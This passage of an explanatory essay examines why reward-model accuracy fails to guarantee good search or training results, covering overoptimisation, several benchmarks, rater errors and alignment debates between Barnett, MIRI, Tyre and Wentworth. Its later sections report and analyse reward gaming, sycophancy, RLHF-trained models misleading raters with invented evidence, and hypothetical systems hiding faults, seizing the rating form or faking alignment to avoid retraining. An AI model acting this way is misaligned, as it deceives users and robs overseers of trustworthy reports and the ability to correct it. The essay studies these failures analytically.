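| 64 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A less accurate predictor can choose better answers than the 99.9% predictor. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve, and a second predictor scores each answer as its true quality plus a random error with the same spread as the quality itself. It ranks only 75% of random pairs correctly. But when it chooses from 1,000 answers, the one it scores highest is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical answer. The 99.9% predictor's choice is on average only 1.2 standard deviations better, because 63% of the time it is an ordinary answer that the predictor happened to overrate. With 16 answers, the more accurate predictor does better, and its choice averages 1.7 standard deviations above a typical answer,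 compared with 1.2 for the other.

A predictor's reliability under a search therefore depends on how large its worst overratings are and how hard the system searches, and accuracy on random pairs measures neither. A test set of a few thousand pairs would contain only a handful of the first predictor's mistakes.

### Reward overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation happens when a search goes too far and the predicted score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Because human judgments would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, and then scored those answers with the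 large model.

When the search consisted of picking the best of $N$ answers, the gain in true score followed a simple curve:

$$\text{gain}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the search has moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at $d=2$, or choosing from about 150 answers, and searching further makes the chosen answer worse. Reinforcement learning produced a different curve that also rose and then fell. Quality declined less with larger reward models.

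The experiment can't capture errors that human raters make, because it treated the large reward model's scores as the truth. Its results show only how far the small models' errors mislead a search.

Overoptimisation can occur with fewer than thousands of samples and outside general-purpose chatbots. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) describes a version of a personal reward model that chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. That version based its score on the model's internal state at the last word or word fragment. The full version combined information from the whole answer and didn't have this problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it, and concluded that accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimisation.

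### Rewording without a change of meaning

A search can only exploit overrated answers that exist, so it helps to know how easily a reward model's ranking of two answers changes for reasons unrelated to quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes are trivial, such as adding quotation marks or putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate real noise, such as typos, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back. A third group is specific to particular subjects, such as shortening the variable names in both programs when the answers are Python code.

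All ten of the leading reward models tested lost accuracy. Some fell below 50% after certain changes, which is worse than random guessing. The top-ranked of the seven ordinary reward models lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always gives its final result in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could get every pair right by detecting the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The model could evidently still tell some correct mathematics from incorrect, but a good part of its original score came from the formatting.

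The drops caused by typos and extra spaces are more worrying than some of the others, because both are common in real text. Another test adds the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the faulty one, and it's hard to say how much a reward model should ignore this. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some of them may have changed which answer was better.

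Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to resist such changes. If $s$ is the human score for answer $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of it, training minimises

$$\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2+\alpha\left(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2.$$

The first term rewards matching the human score, and the second penalises scoring the paraphrase differently. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

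| RewardBench section | Standard model, original pairs | Standard model, altered pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model is less accurate on the original pairs in every section, so a developer who chose by benchmark score would reject it. But when each model picked the best of 64 answers, an LLM judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's picks more often than the standard model's. Its highest win rate across several such comparisons was 59%, a modest lead that no human checked. The training also helped with changes the model had never seen, though the model still lost about 16 points on reasoning.

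### Overrating particular models' answers

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for reward model errors that depend on which chatbot wrote the answer. They had five reward models score many chatbots' answers to the same 805 questions, then compared each chatbot's average score with its rating from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Chatbots with higher human ratings tended to get higher scores, but some scored much higher than their human ratings justified. The most overrated was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model whose average score was sometimes higher than those of much stronger models.

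To measure the problem, they compare two win rates for a pair of chatbots. $P$ is the win rate that their Arena ratings imply, and $\hat{P}$ is the win rate according to the reward model:

$$\text{mismatch}=\frac{|\hat{P}-P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)}.$$

If people would prefer the first chatbot 45% of the time and the reward model implies 80%, the mismatch is $0.35/0.55\approx0.64$. Zhu and colleagues found a mismatch of about this size for a Skywork reward model comparing the Gemma model with GPT-4o-mini. Of the other four reward models, three had a mismatch between 0.51 and 0.55, and one had 0.16.

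The overrated chatbots had all been trained on preference data. The search example would lead us to expect this, because such training moves a chatbot towards responses that the preference labels rate highly, including those rated highly by mistake. Zhu and colleagues suspect that shared training methods or datasets are the cause, but didn't test this directly.

The researchers correct the mismatch by adding a constant to all of the overrated chatbot's scores, chosen so that the reward model's win rate matches the human one. They then relabel the pairs with the adjusted scores and retrain the reward model. After retraining, the Skywork model's accuracy on the chat section of RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between answers, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. The mismatch also shrank for two chatbots that the researchers hadn't used in the correction. The reward model that started with the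 smallest mismatch gained almost nothing.

Style explains some of the overrating. Before the correction, the winning answers in the training pairs contained emojis 2.4 times as often as the losing ones, and afterwards 0.6 times as often. The correction may have gone too far, because it lowers the score of every answer from the overrated chatbot by the same amount, including answers that deserved their score. The retrained model may therefore have learned to penalise that chatbot's style.

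### Picking the best of several answers

Some newer benchmarks test a task closer to a search, in which the reward model must find the best of several answers. Scores on these tests are lower, but much of the drop comes from having to get several comparisons right at once. In *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o picked the more helpful of two answers 82% of the time, but ranked the best answer above all of its rivals (at least two per list) only 64% of the time. If errors against two rivals were independent, 82% accuracy on pairs would give about 66% on a list of three, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a new weakness.

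*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench built on this principle. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real chatbot users and had never been public. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these last questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

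When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best score was 77.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B fell from 93.8% to 75.8%. A model that beats each of three wrong answers 93.8% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 83%, so more than half of the fall could come from the format alone. Later in 2025, Liu and colleagues reported 84.1% for their 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model and 86.5% for the version trained with the discarded pairs added back.

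These scores measure correctness, which Malik and colleagues chose because human preferences are subjective. As with the first RewardBench, a high score is not evidence that a model can predict votes. QRM-Gemma-2-27B came second at release with 76.7%, but it barely beat guessing on the Arena votes.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. One language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. This is the best evidence in this section that accuracy can carry over to a search, but a search of 16 answers is small. In the example at the start, a search of that size found an overrated answer only 1.6% of the time. The 113 reward models also ranged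 from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and most of the seven tests have answers that a computer can check.

Benchmark scores were a weaker guide to how well reward models worked in training. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small chat model, with reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from about 50% to 69% on the benchmark produced chat models of similar quality, so above a fairly low threshold, a higher score did not lead to a better chat model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse chat models.

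Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chat model had different starting points, even though both descended from Meta's Llama 3.1. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than download the top model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* similarly found that RewardBench scores did not predict the outcome of training.

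### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks answers with perfect accuracy can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write.

Suppose a language model writes answer A half the time, a worse answer B almost all the rest of the time, and each of a thousand terrible answers very rarely. Reward scores must lie between −1 and 1. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.99, and ranks the terrible answers below them in the right order, so its accuracy is 100%. A second gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −1, but ranks the terrible answers in reverse order. Its accuracy over all pairs is close to zero, because nearly all pairs consist of two terrible answers.

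The second reward model is better for training the language model, at least at first. Training pushes the language model towards answer A in proportion to the gap between A's score and B's. This gap is 0.01 with the first reward model and 2 with the second, so the push is 200 times stronger with the second. The second reward model's mistakes hardly matter, because they are on answers the language model almost never writes.

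Razin and colleagues express this through the variance of the scores over the answers $y$ that the current language model produces:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_y\left[\left(r(x,y)-\bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score for prompt $x$. They prove that the time needed to improve the answers by a given amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes the minimum time about ten times longer. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and so it says nothing about $V$. The variance also depends on which answers the language model tends to write, so the same reward model can be a good teacher for one language model and a bad one for another. That might explain part of the *RewardBench 2* result on different starting points, although Malik and colleagues didn't measure the variance.

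The proofs make simplifying assumptions, such as that each training step is calculated exactly, and some of them treat each possible answer as a separate adjustable quantity. Razin and colleagues ran experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some experiments, a learned reward model with a higher variance gave better results than the true reward it approximated.

Slow training is a smaller problem than overoptimisation, since it wastes computing time rather than making the language model's answers worse. The inaccurate teacher's advantage also may not last. If the teacher scored one of the terrible answers above A, enough training would eventually lead the language model to produce that answer.

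### Reward models that approve of their own results

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested personal reward models, including LoRe, in the job they are meant to do. Training a separate chatbot for every user would cost too much, so they used the reward model to steer a shared language model as it writes. At each step, the system considers the likeliest next words and picks the one with the highest value of

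$$\ln\pi(\text{word})+\lambda\,r(\text{word}),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the word, $r$ is the personal reward and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts.

They report that a reward model's accuracy correlates at only 0.08 to 0.31 with its results after steering. The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Those results record how often the whole formula above, applied to existing answers, favours the one that the user preferred, so they don't measure the quality of text the system wrote. The figures come from eight methods on one dataset of summaries. With so few methods, unrelated rankings would often give a value of 0.3 by chance, and the data can't rule out a moderate relation either.

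To measure the quality of the writing, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a system reads the abstract of a research paper and writes a title in the author's style. The title is scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with the author's real title. The correlation between accuracy and this score was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few methods. The table shows results for the largest language model, which has 7 billion parameters.

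| Method | Reward model's accuracy | How often it prefers its own steered title to an unsteered one | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| Pooled reward model, second version | 84.7% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| GenARM, a pooled model built for steering | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| VPL, another personal method | 43.6% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
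| Similar examples from the user in the prompt, no reward model | | | 48.9 |

The first pooled model is 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles produced with the two models are equally close to the real ones. GenARM scored its own title above the unsteered one 99.8% of the time, although its title overlapped slightly less with the real one. Many earlier studies of steering evaluated their results this way, using the same reward model that did the steering, and the table shows that such a test is weak evidence that the steering worked.

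I am more cautious about the wider conclusion that accuracy doesn't matter for personal reward models. The first pooled model, LoRe and a third method scored within 0.05 points of one another at all four sizes of language model. Their rewards probably hardly affected the wording, in which case the experiment is better evidence about this way of steering than about the value of an accurate reward model. Word overlap with the author's title is also a rough measure, since an author might be just as happy with a title in different words.

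The practical advice is better supported, because putting a few of the user's own past choices in the prompt beat every reward model in the table without any training. Rezk and colleagues also found that personal reward models often failed at the basic task of predicting users' choices. On the full set of PRISM choices from new users, the pooled model was right 64.5% of the time and the best personal model 62.7%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a newer test for such models, but its rankings correlate with later results at only 0.26 when the models are used to pick the best of several answers and 0.37 when they are used for training. The older tests it was compared with had lower correlations.

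### When the raters are wrong

In all the failures above, the reward model predicts human judgment incorrectly. Another kind of failure occurs when the model correctly predicts the raters' judgments but the raters are mistaken, and a better reward model makes this worse.

Suppose raters make 100 comparisons, each between a correct and an incorrect answer. In 80, the error is easy to see, and 90% of raters prefer the correct answer. In the other 20, the incorrect answer sounds more confident, and 70% of raters prefer it.

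| Predictor | Matches a rater's vote | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the raters' favourite | 86% | 80% |
| Always picks the correct answer | 78% | 100% |

A developer who selects by held-out accuracy will choose the first predictor. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the first predictor scores 100% against the majority of a large panel and the second scores 80%. A search then makes the problem worse, because the language model learns to write more of the confident errors.

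Several studies have found raters making errors of this kind. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write more and less assertive answers, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors raters noticed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake to one that corrected it. Arena voters' preference for longer answers is a milder example, and is an error only when the extra text adds nothing.

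*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of how training affects such errors. The researchers used RLHF to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. People approved the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed people's simple tests.

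People with an hour for each program would have caught more of the faults, but commercial raters and most users also work quickly.

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, tests with a small number of users had suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test users' ratings.

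Letting raters check answers with search engines and other tools, as Liu and colleagues did, can remove some of these errors. But a model trained on the checked labels predicts what people would say after checking, so it should mispredict the votes of unaided raters who would believe a confidently stated error.

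## What arguments about alignment need from rating prediction

When raters make predictable mistakes, a model can predict their ratings more accurately by copying those mistakes. People who argue about AI alignment therefore disagree about what accurate prediction implies. Some think it shows that specifying what people want is easier than pessimists expected, while others think it is irrelevant or even part of the danger. The accuracy figures are directly relevant to only some of these arguments.

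### GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued that GPT-4 had made one part of alignment look easier. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI. MIRI's researchers had often illustrated the alignment problem with wishes that go wrong. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

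Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected a very capable AI to understand what people want. But an AI could hide that understanding by lying or staying silent. He thinks MIRI also expected it to be hard to build an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and judges it about as reliably as an ordinary person would. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, or that alignment as a whole is easy.

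This argument needs parity with a single rater, meaning that the model agrees with a person about as often as another person does. The evidence for parity is fairly good. GPT-4 reached it on MT-Bench, and GPT-5.4 exceeded it in the study of life stories, which is closer to judging outcomes than rating chatbot answers is. The study of moral ratings is less favourable, but it compared models with an average over 940 people, a stricter standard than Barnett's.

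A single rater is an easy standard to meet when people disagree a lot, as they do on MT-Bench. Barnett could reply that the wishes in MIRI's stories aren't controversial. Nearly everyone wants the mother carried out alive, so a model can get this right without knowing anything about the person who made the wish. His argument is weaker for wishes people disagree about. Yudkowsky's essay on the burning building is about capturing all the judgments one particular person would make, and models are still poor at predicting where a person's judgments differ from the group's.

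### Whether knowing was ever the hard part

Soares replied that MIRI had never considered knowledge of human values the main obstacle, and that the hard part is getting an AI to care about them. He had warned in an earlier paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He also recalled predicting, around the start of 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. GPT-4's good answers therefore didn't surprise him or make him more optimistic. Yudkowsky answered that putting something into a system's predictions is much easier than putting it into its preferences.

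Barnett said this rebutted a claim he hadn't made. He read MIRI as having described two hard problems: specifying a function that captures human values, and getting an AI to pursue it. He considered GPT-4 progress on the first. Soares's 2017 talk partly supports him, because Soares placed much of the critical work in designing a process that learns what people value. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, denied that the group had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem. Barnett says MIRI's current arguments matter far more than its old ones.

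Soares also argued that answering ethical questions as well as a person does isn't enough to specify a goal. A model may answer correctly when asked what to do if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but a powerful system's goal has to remain good when the system searches very hard for ways to achieve it. Soares doesn't think ordinary people can state such a goal directly either. Careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the system at whatever they would conclude after long reflection. He thinks using a language model's imitation of those people instead would be risky, because small errors in imitating their reflection could grow into large differences in what the model recommends.

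Barnett replied that GPT-4 grasps moral nuances well beyond the flat tyre example. He asked Soares to name something people can do in this area that models won't be able to do by 2028. Soares answered that a model trained only on text from before 1990 wouldn't come up with the idea of indirect specification by itself. No study of rating prediction tests whether a model can come up with ideas like that.

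The measurements favour Soares on whether a human-level judge can safely serve as a goal. The overoptimisation experiments showed that a predictor that does well on ordinary pairs can still mislead a system that searches hard for high-scoring outputs. One of Barnett's critics compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. The call would also give a developer roughly human judgment, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another participant objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be built into the system and check every decision. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help with plans that would fool both the model and the stranger.

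Accuracy figures can't establish whether a model cares about what people value, because a model that shares their values and one whose only goal is high ratings could give identical verdicts on a held-out set. Another participant pointed out that it is equally hard to show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that AI systems acquire knowledge more easily than good goals. In his account, a system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, which training corrects, but training has nothing to correct when a bad goal leads to the right behaviour on every training example. Critics reply that developers choose what to reward, so they can penalise bad behaviour as firmly as false beliefs. Bensinger answers that a system might behave well only because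 it has worked out that this serves some unrelated goal, and it would then earn the same reward as a system with the intended goal.

### Why higher accuracy gives no comfort

In point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best explanation of their ratings has to include those errors. A system that predicted ratings perfectly would therefore predict which bad actions people rate highly. He expects that such a system would kill the raters if it also maximised their ratings.

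Suppose a system has to repair a faulty program, and a rater scores the result out of 10. In the third action in the table, the system replaces the rater's score with its own.

| Action | True value | Recorded rating | Rating expected by a naive predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair most faults and report the rest | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Repair a few and hide the others | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Take control of the rating form | −100 | 10 | 0 |

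The naive predictor doesn't account for raters missing hidden faults or for a system tampering with the form. It ranks all three pairs of actions in the wrong order, but a system following it would still make the honest repair. A system following a perfect predictor of recorded ratings would take over the form. Ordinary test data would barely show this difference between the predictors, because it contains few well-hidden faults and no tampering.

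The studies of confident and flattering answers support the first half of Yudkowsky's argument in point 20, that an accurate predictor learns raters' errors. The argument concerns errors that most raters share. Critics object that neural networks cope well with bad labels, and in one experiment a network learned to read handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one. But when researchers skewed the wrong labels towards one particular wrong answer, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% as that answer became as common as the correct one.

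OpenAI's 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation are a closer test. A weak model played the fallible rater, and a stronger model learned from its labels. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could see whether the stronger model learned the truth or the mistakes. For two-way language questions, the charts suggest that the weak model was right about 60% of the time. The stronger model agreed with it on roughly 90% of the questions it got right and, at a middling size, 70% of those it got wrong. These rough figures give

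$$\text{match with the weak model's labels}=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.7=82\%,$$

$$\text{match with the true answers}=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3=66\%.$$

If the stronger model had predicted its rater perfectly, its accuracy on the questions themselves would have fallen from 66% to 60%.

The stronger model may not have learned all those mistakes from its rater, since some questions may be hard enough to fool both models. Testing this fairly would require a comparison with the same strong model trained on true answers. Larger models also repeated fewer of the weak model's errors. That is encouraging for developers who want a system to avoid its raters' mistakes, but it also means that models got worse at predicting those mistakes as they got larger. In a separate test with easily predictable errors, the stronger models copied far more of them, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on predictable errors.

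These measurements give much less support to the second half of the argument, about maximising ratings. Some alignment researchers reject the assumption that a system trained with rewards will seek rewards. They see reward as a tool that shapes the system's behaviour without necessarily becoming the system's goal.

### Approximately right everywhere

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth (2023) discuss why a predictable bias in ratings would be fatal rather than merely harmful. Tyre doesn't see why a reward model has to be exact. He suggests that if it is wrong in some places, people will lose something in those places. Wentworth replies that calling the errors a bias makes them sound small, when in some situations ratings are wildly different from what people want. He would accept an approximation that is roughly right everywhere.

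It is easy to show why that condition is enough. Let $V(x)$ be the true value of action $x$ and $r(x)$ the predicted score, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\hat{x}$ is the action with the highest predicted score and $x^*$ is the best action, then

$$V(\hat{x})\;\ge\;r(\hat{x})-\varepsilon\;\ge\;r(x^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V(x^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

If a predictor's error never exceeds half a point on a ten-point scale, the action with the highest predicted rating is at most one point worse than the best available action, no matter how many actions are searched. A small average error gives no such guarantee, because a search can find the rare action that the predictor badly overrates.

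Wentworth's argument therefore depends on the largest error over everything the system might do. Held-out accuracy can't measure this, because it is an average over the pairs someone happened to collect. Tyre notes that some situations are too unlikely to matter. But he also expects powerful AI to create options that nobody foresaw, so the range of situations that matter to him is close to Wentworth's "everywhere".

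A predictor that is right everywhere would be sufficient, but it isn't always necessary. One commenter on the dialogue notes that a search that optimizes hard can still find very good outcomes if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. Another objects that this treats the rating as the true value plus independent noise, while the worry is that ratings and value become almost unrelated in unfamiliar situations. Both could be right about different predictors, and accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show which case applies.

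Wentworth illustrates the gap between how people rate things and what they want with a day at a theme park. The queues take up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of the memory, so a rating given afterwards makes the day seem better than it was. He argues that even mild pressure to increase such ratings can produce lives that look good but don't feel good. The example plausibly explains a familiar disappointment, but it is far from evidence of a fatal error. Wentworth's case for a fatal error relies on what a capable system would do to obtain ratings.

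### What training makes a system aim at

Tyre suggests giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, from picnics to finishing a hard project. With enough examples, the AI might learn a concept of happiness that is right in every respect that matters. He doesn't need it to be exactly his own concept, which is vague anyway. He wouldn't mind if the AI preferred happy people who run on computers, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with figures that act happy and feel nothing.

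Wentworth agrees that an AI would probably learn something like the human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples. He also thinks things might go well if the AI aimed at that concept. But he expects training on ratings to make it aim at the rating process instead. Whenever the behaviour that gets the highest rating in training differs from the behaviour that makes people happiest, the AI earns more reward by pursuing the rating. Similarly, in the earlier example, always picking the raters' favourite matched more votes than always picking the correct answer.

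In Wentworth's account, the danger comes when the system has more power than it had in training. If it aims at the raters' button presses, it might lock the raters into suits that force them to press "thumbs up". If it aims at the recorded ratings, it might take over the database and fill it with good scores.

Tyre is unconvinced, partly because developers would heavily penalise such behaviour if it appeared in a simulated test. He also doubts that a system would have a clear model of its raters early in training. Simpler motives, such as not hurting people, might form first, because "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" lead more naturally to a rule about people's bodies than to a theory of how raters behave. A system with such a motive might protect it by going along with the raters' errors during training to avoid being changed, and then go back to caring about people. Tyre admits that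 this scenario is bizarre, and that his hope requires the system to generalise enough to learn a rule against harm, but not so far that it works out the rating process behind every example.

In response to the simulated tests, Wentworth argues that a system that understood its training would behave well in them, because it would know that real people were watching and would mark it down for attacking the simulated raters. Outside the test, the same aim of getting high ratings would favour attacking the real raters. The system would need only an accurate picture of where ratings come from, not a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

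Wentworth is less certain about the simple motives Tyre suggests an AI might learn early. Humans combine instincts with general planning, and Wentworth expects a highly capable AI to rely more on planning, which would leave less room for such motives. But he allows that this depends on how AI develops. Tyre replies that GPT-4 is already quite general and seems more like a collection of overlapping habits than a planner with one aim. By the end, Tyre considers Wentworth's argument a good guess about very capable systems, but expects to be surprised by what happens.

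Tyre's doubts are reasonable, because the argument assumes a particular kind of mind and nobody has shown that training produces it. A useful test would be to train systems on ratings that differ from the intended quality in known ways, then see which of the two they pursue in unfamiliar situations. The RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues is a step toward this. Their models became better at winning approval without becoming more accurate, as Wentworth would predict. But habits that happened to earn approval would explain this result just as well as an aim of getting high ratings.

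Wentworth and Tyre agree that the problem would shrink if raters knew everything relevant, because ratings and real quality would then never differ in training. Wentworth points out that a system could still learn to pursue either one, and the two might differ later. Tyre suggests that it might be enough for raters to know everything the AI knows. Wentworth answers "maybe", because a system could still have harmful habits whose consequences it never considers.

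### Why the order of events matters

Barnett suspects that MIRI thought specifying values was so hard partly because it expected AI to understand language only shortly before becoming extremely capable. That would have been too late to make use of the understanding. But language ability came early, and one of Barnett's critics at MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen this.

If AI systems can predict human judgment well while they are still too weak to do great harm, developers can use the predictor as a training target and test it. They can search for answers that it overrates, have careful people check them, and retrain. Developers can usually recover from mistakes at this stage, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update within days. They may not get another chance after a serious mistake if good prediction comes only with systems that can already do great harm.

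Early prediction also has a disadvantage, because the system in training can use the same knowledge about raters. Language models learn a good deal about what people believe, praise and overlook from vast amounts of human text before RLHF begins. This weakens Tyre's hope that simple motives form before the system has a model of its raters, but doesn't rule it out, since models also learn ideas such as not hurting people from the same text.

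The accuracy figures suggest that models still predict raters' judgments only roughly, especially those of individuals. But a system doesn't need to predict a particular person's taste in jokes to exploit raters, since it may be enough to predict that people rarely check citations.

Yudkowsky doubts that an early start helps very much. He argues that developers can safely train and test only systems too weak to be dangerous, so good behaviour has to carry over to much more capable systems with options the weaker ones never had. Some problems may also appear only later, such as a system deliberately acting better aligned than it is. If that problem is about midway in the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear, he reasons, around half of them will first appear after it.

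Optimists reply that developers can study failures now, fix them, and check whether the fixes still work on slightly larger models. This advantage of early prediction applies only to failures that somebody notices. Developers are least likely to notice errors they share with their raters, and researchers can't detect those errors if human ratings are their only standard. To find them, researchers need a better standard than the raters' judgment, such as questions with known answers.

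Events in 2026 make timing a more pressing question. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that agents in one hacking incident seemed driven mainly by learning how a scorer worked, although the scorer was not a human rater. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, one level above High in its safety framework. Developers who want to test a rating predictor by having such a model search for the predictor's mistakes can no longer assume that the model is too weak to do serious damage, even though hacking ability falls far short of the power to kill everyone that Yudkowsky has in mind.
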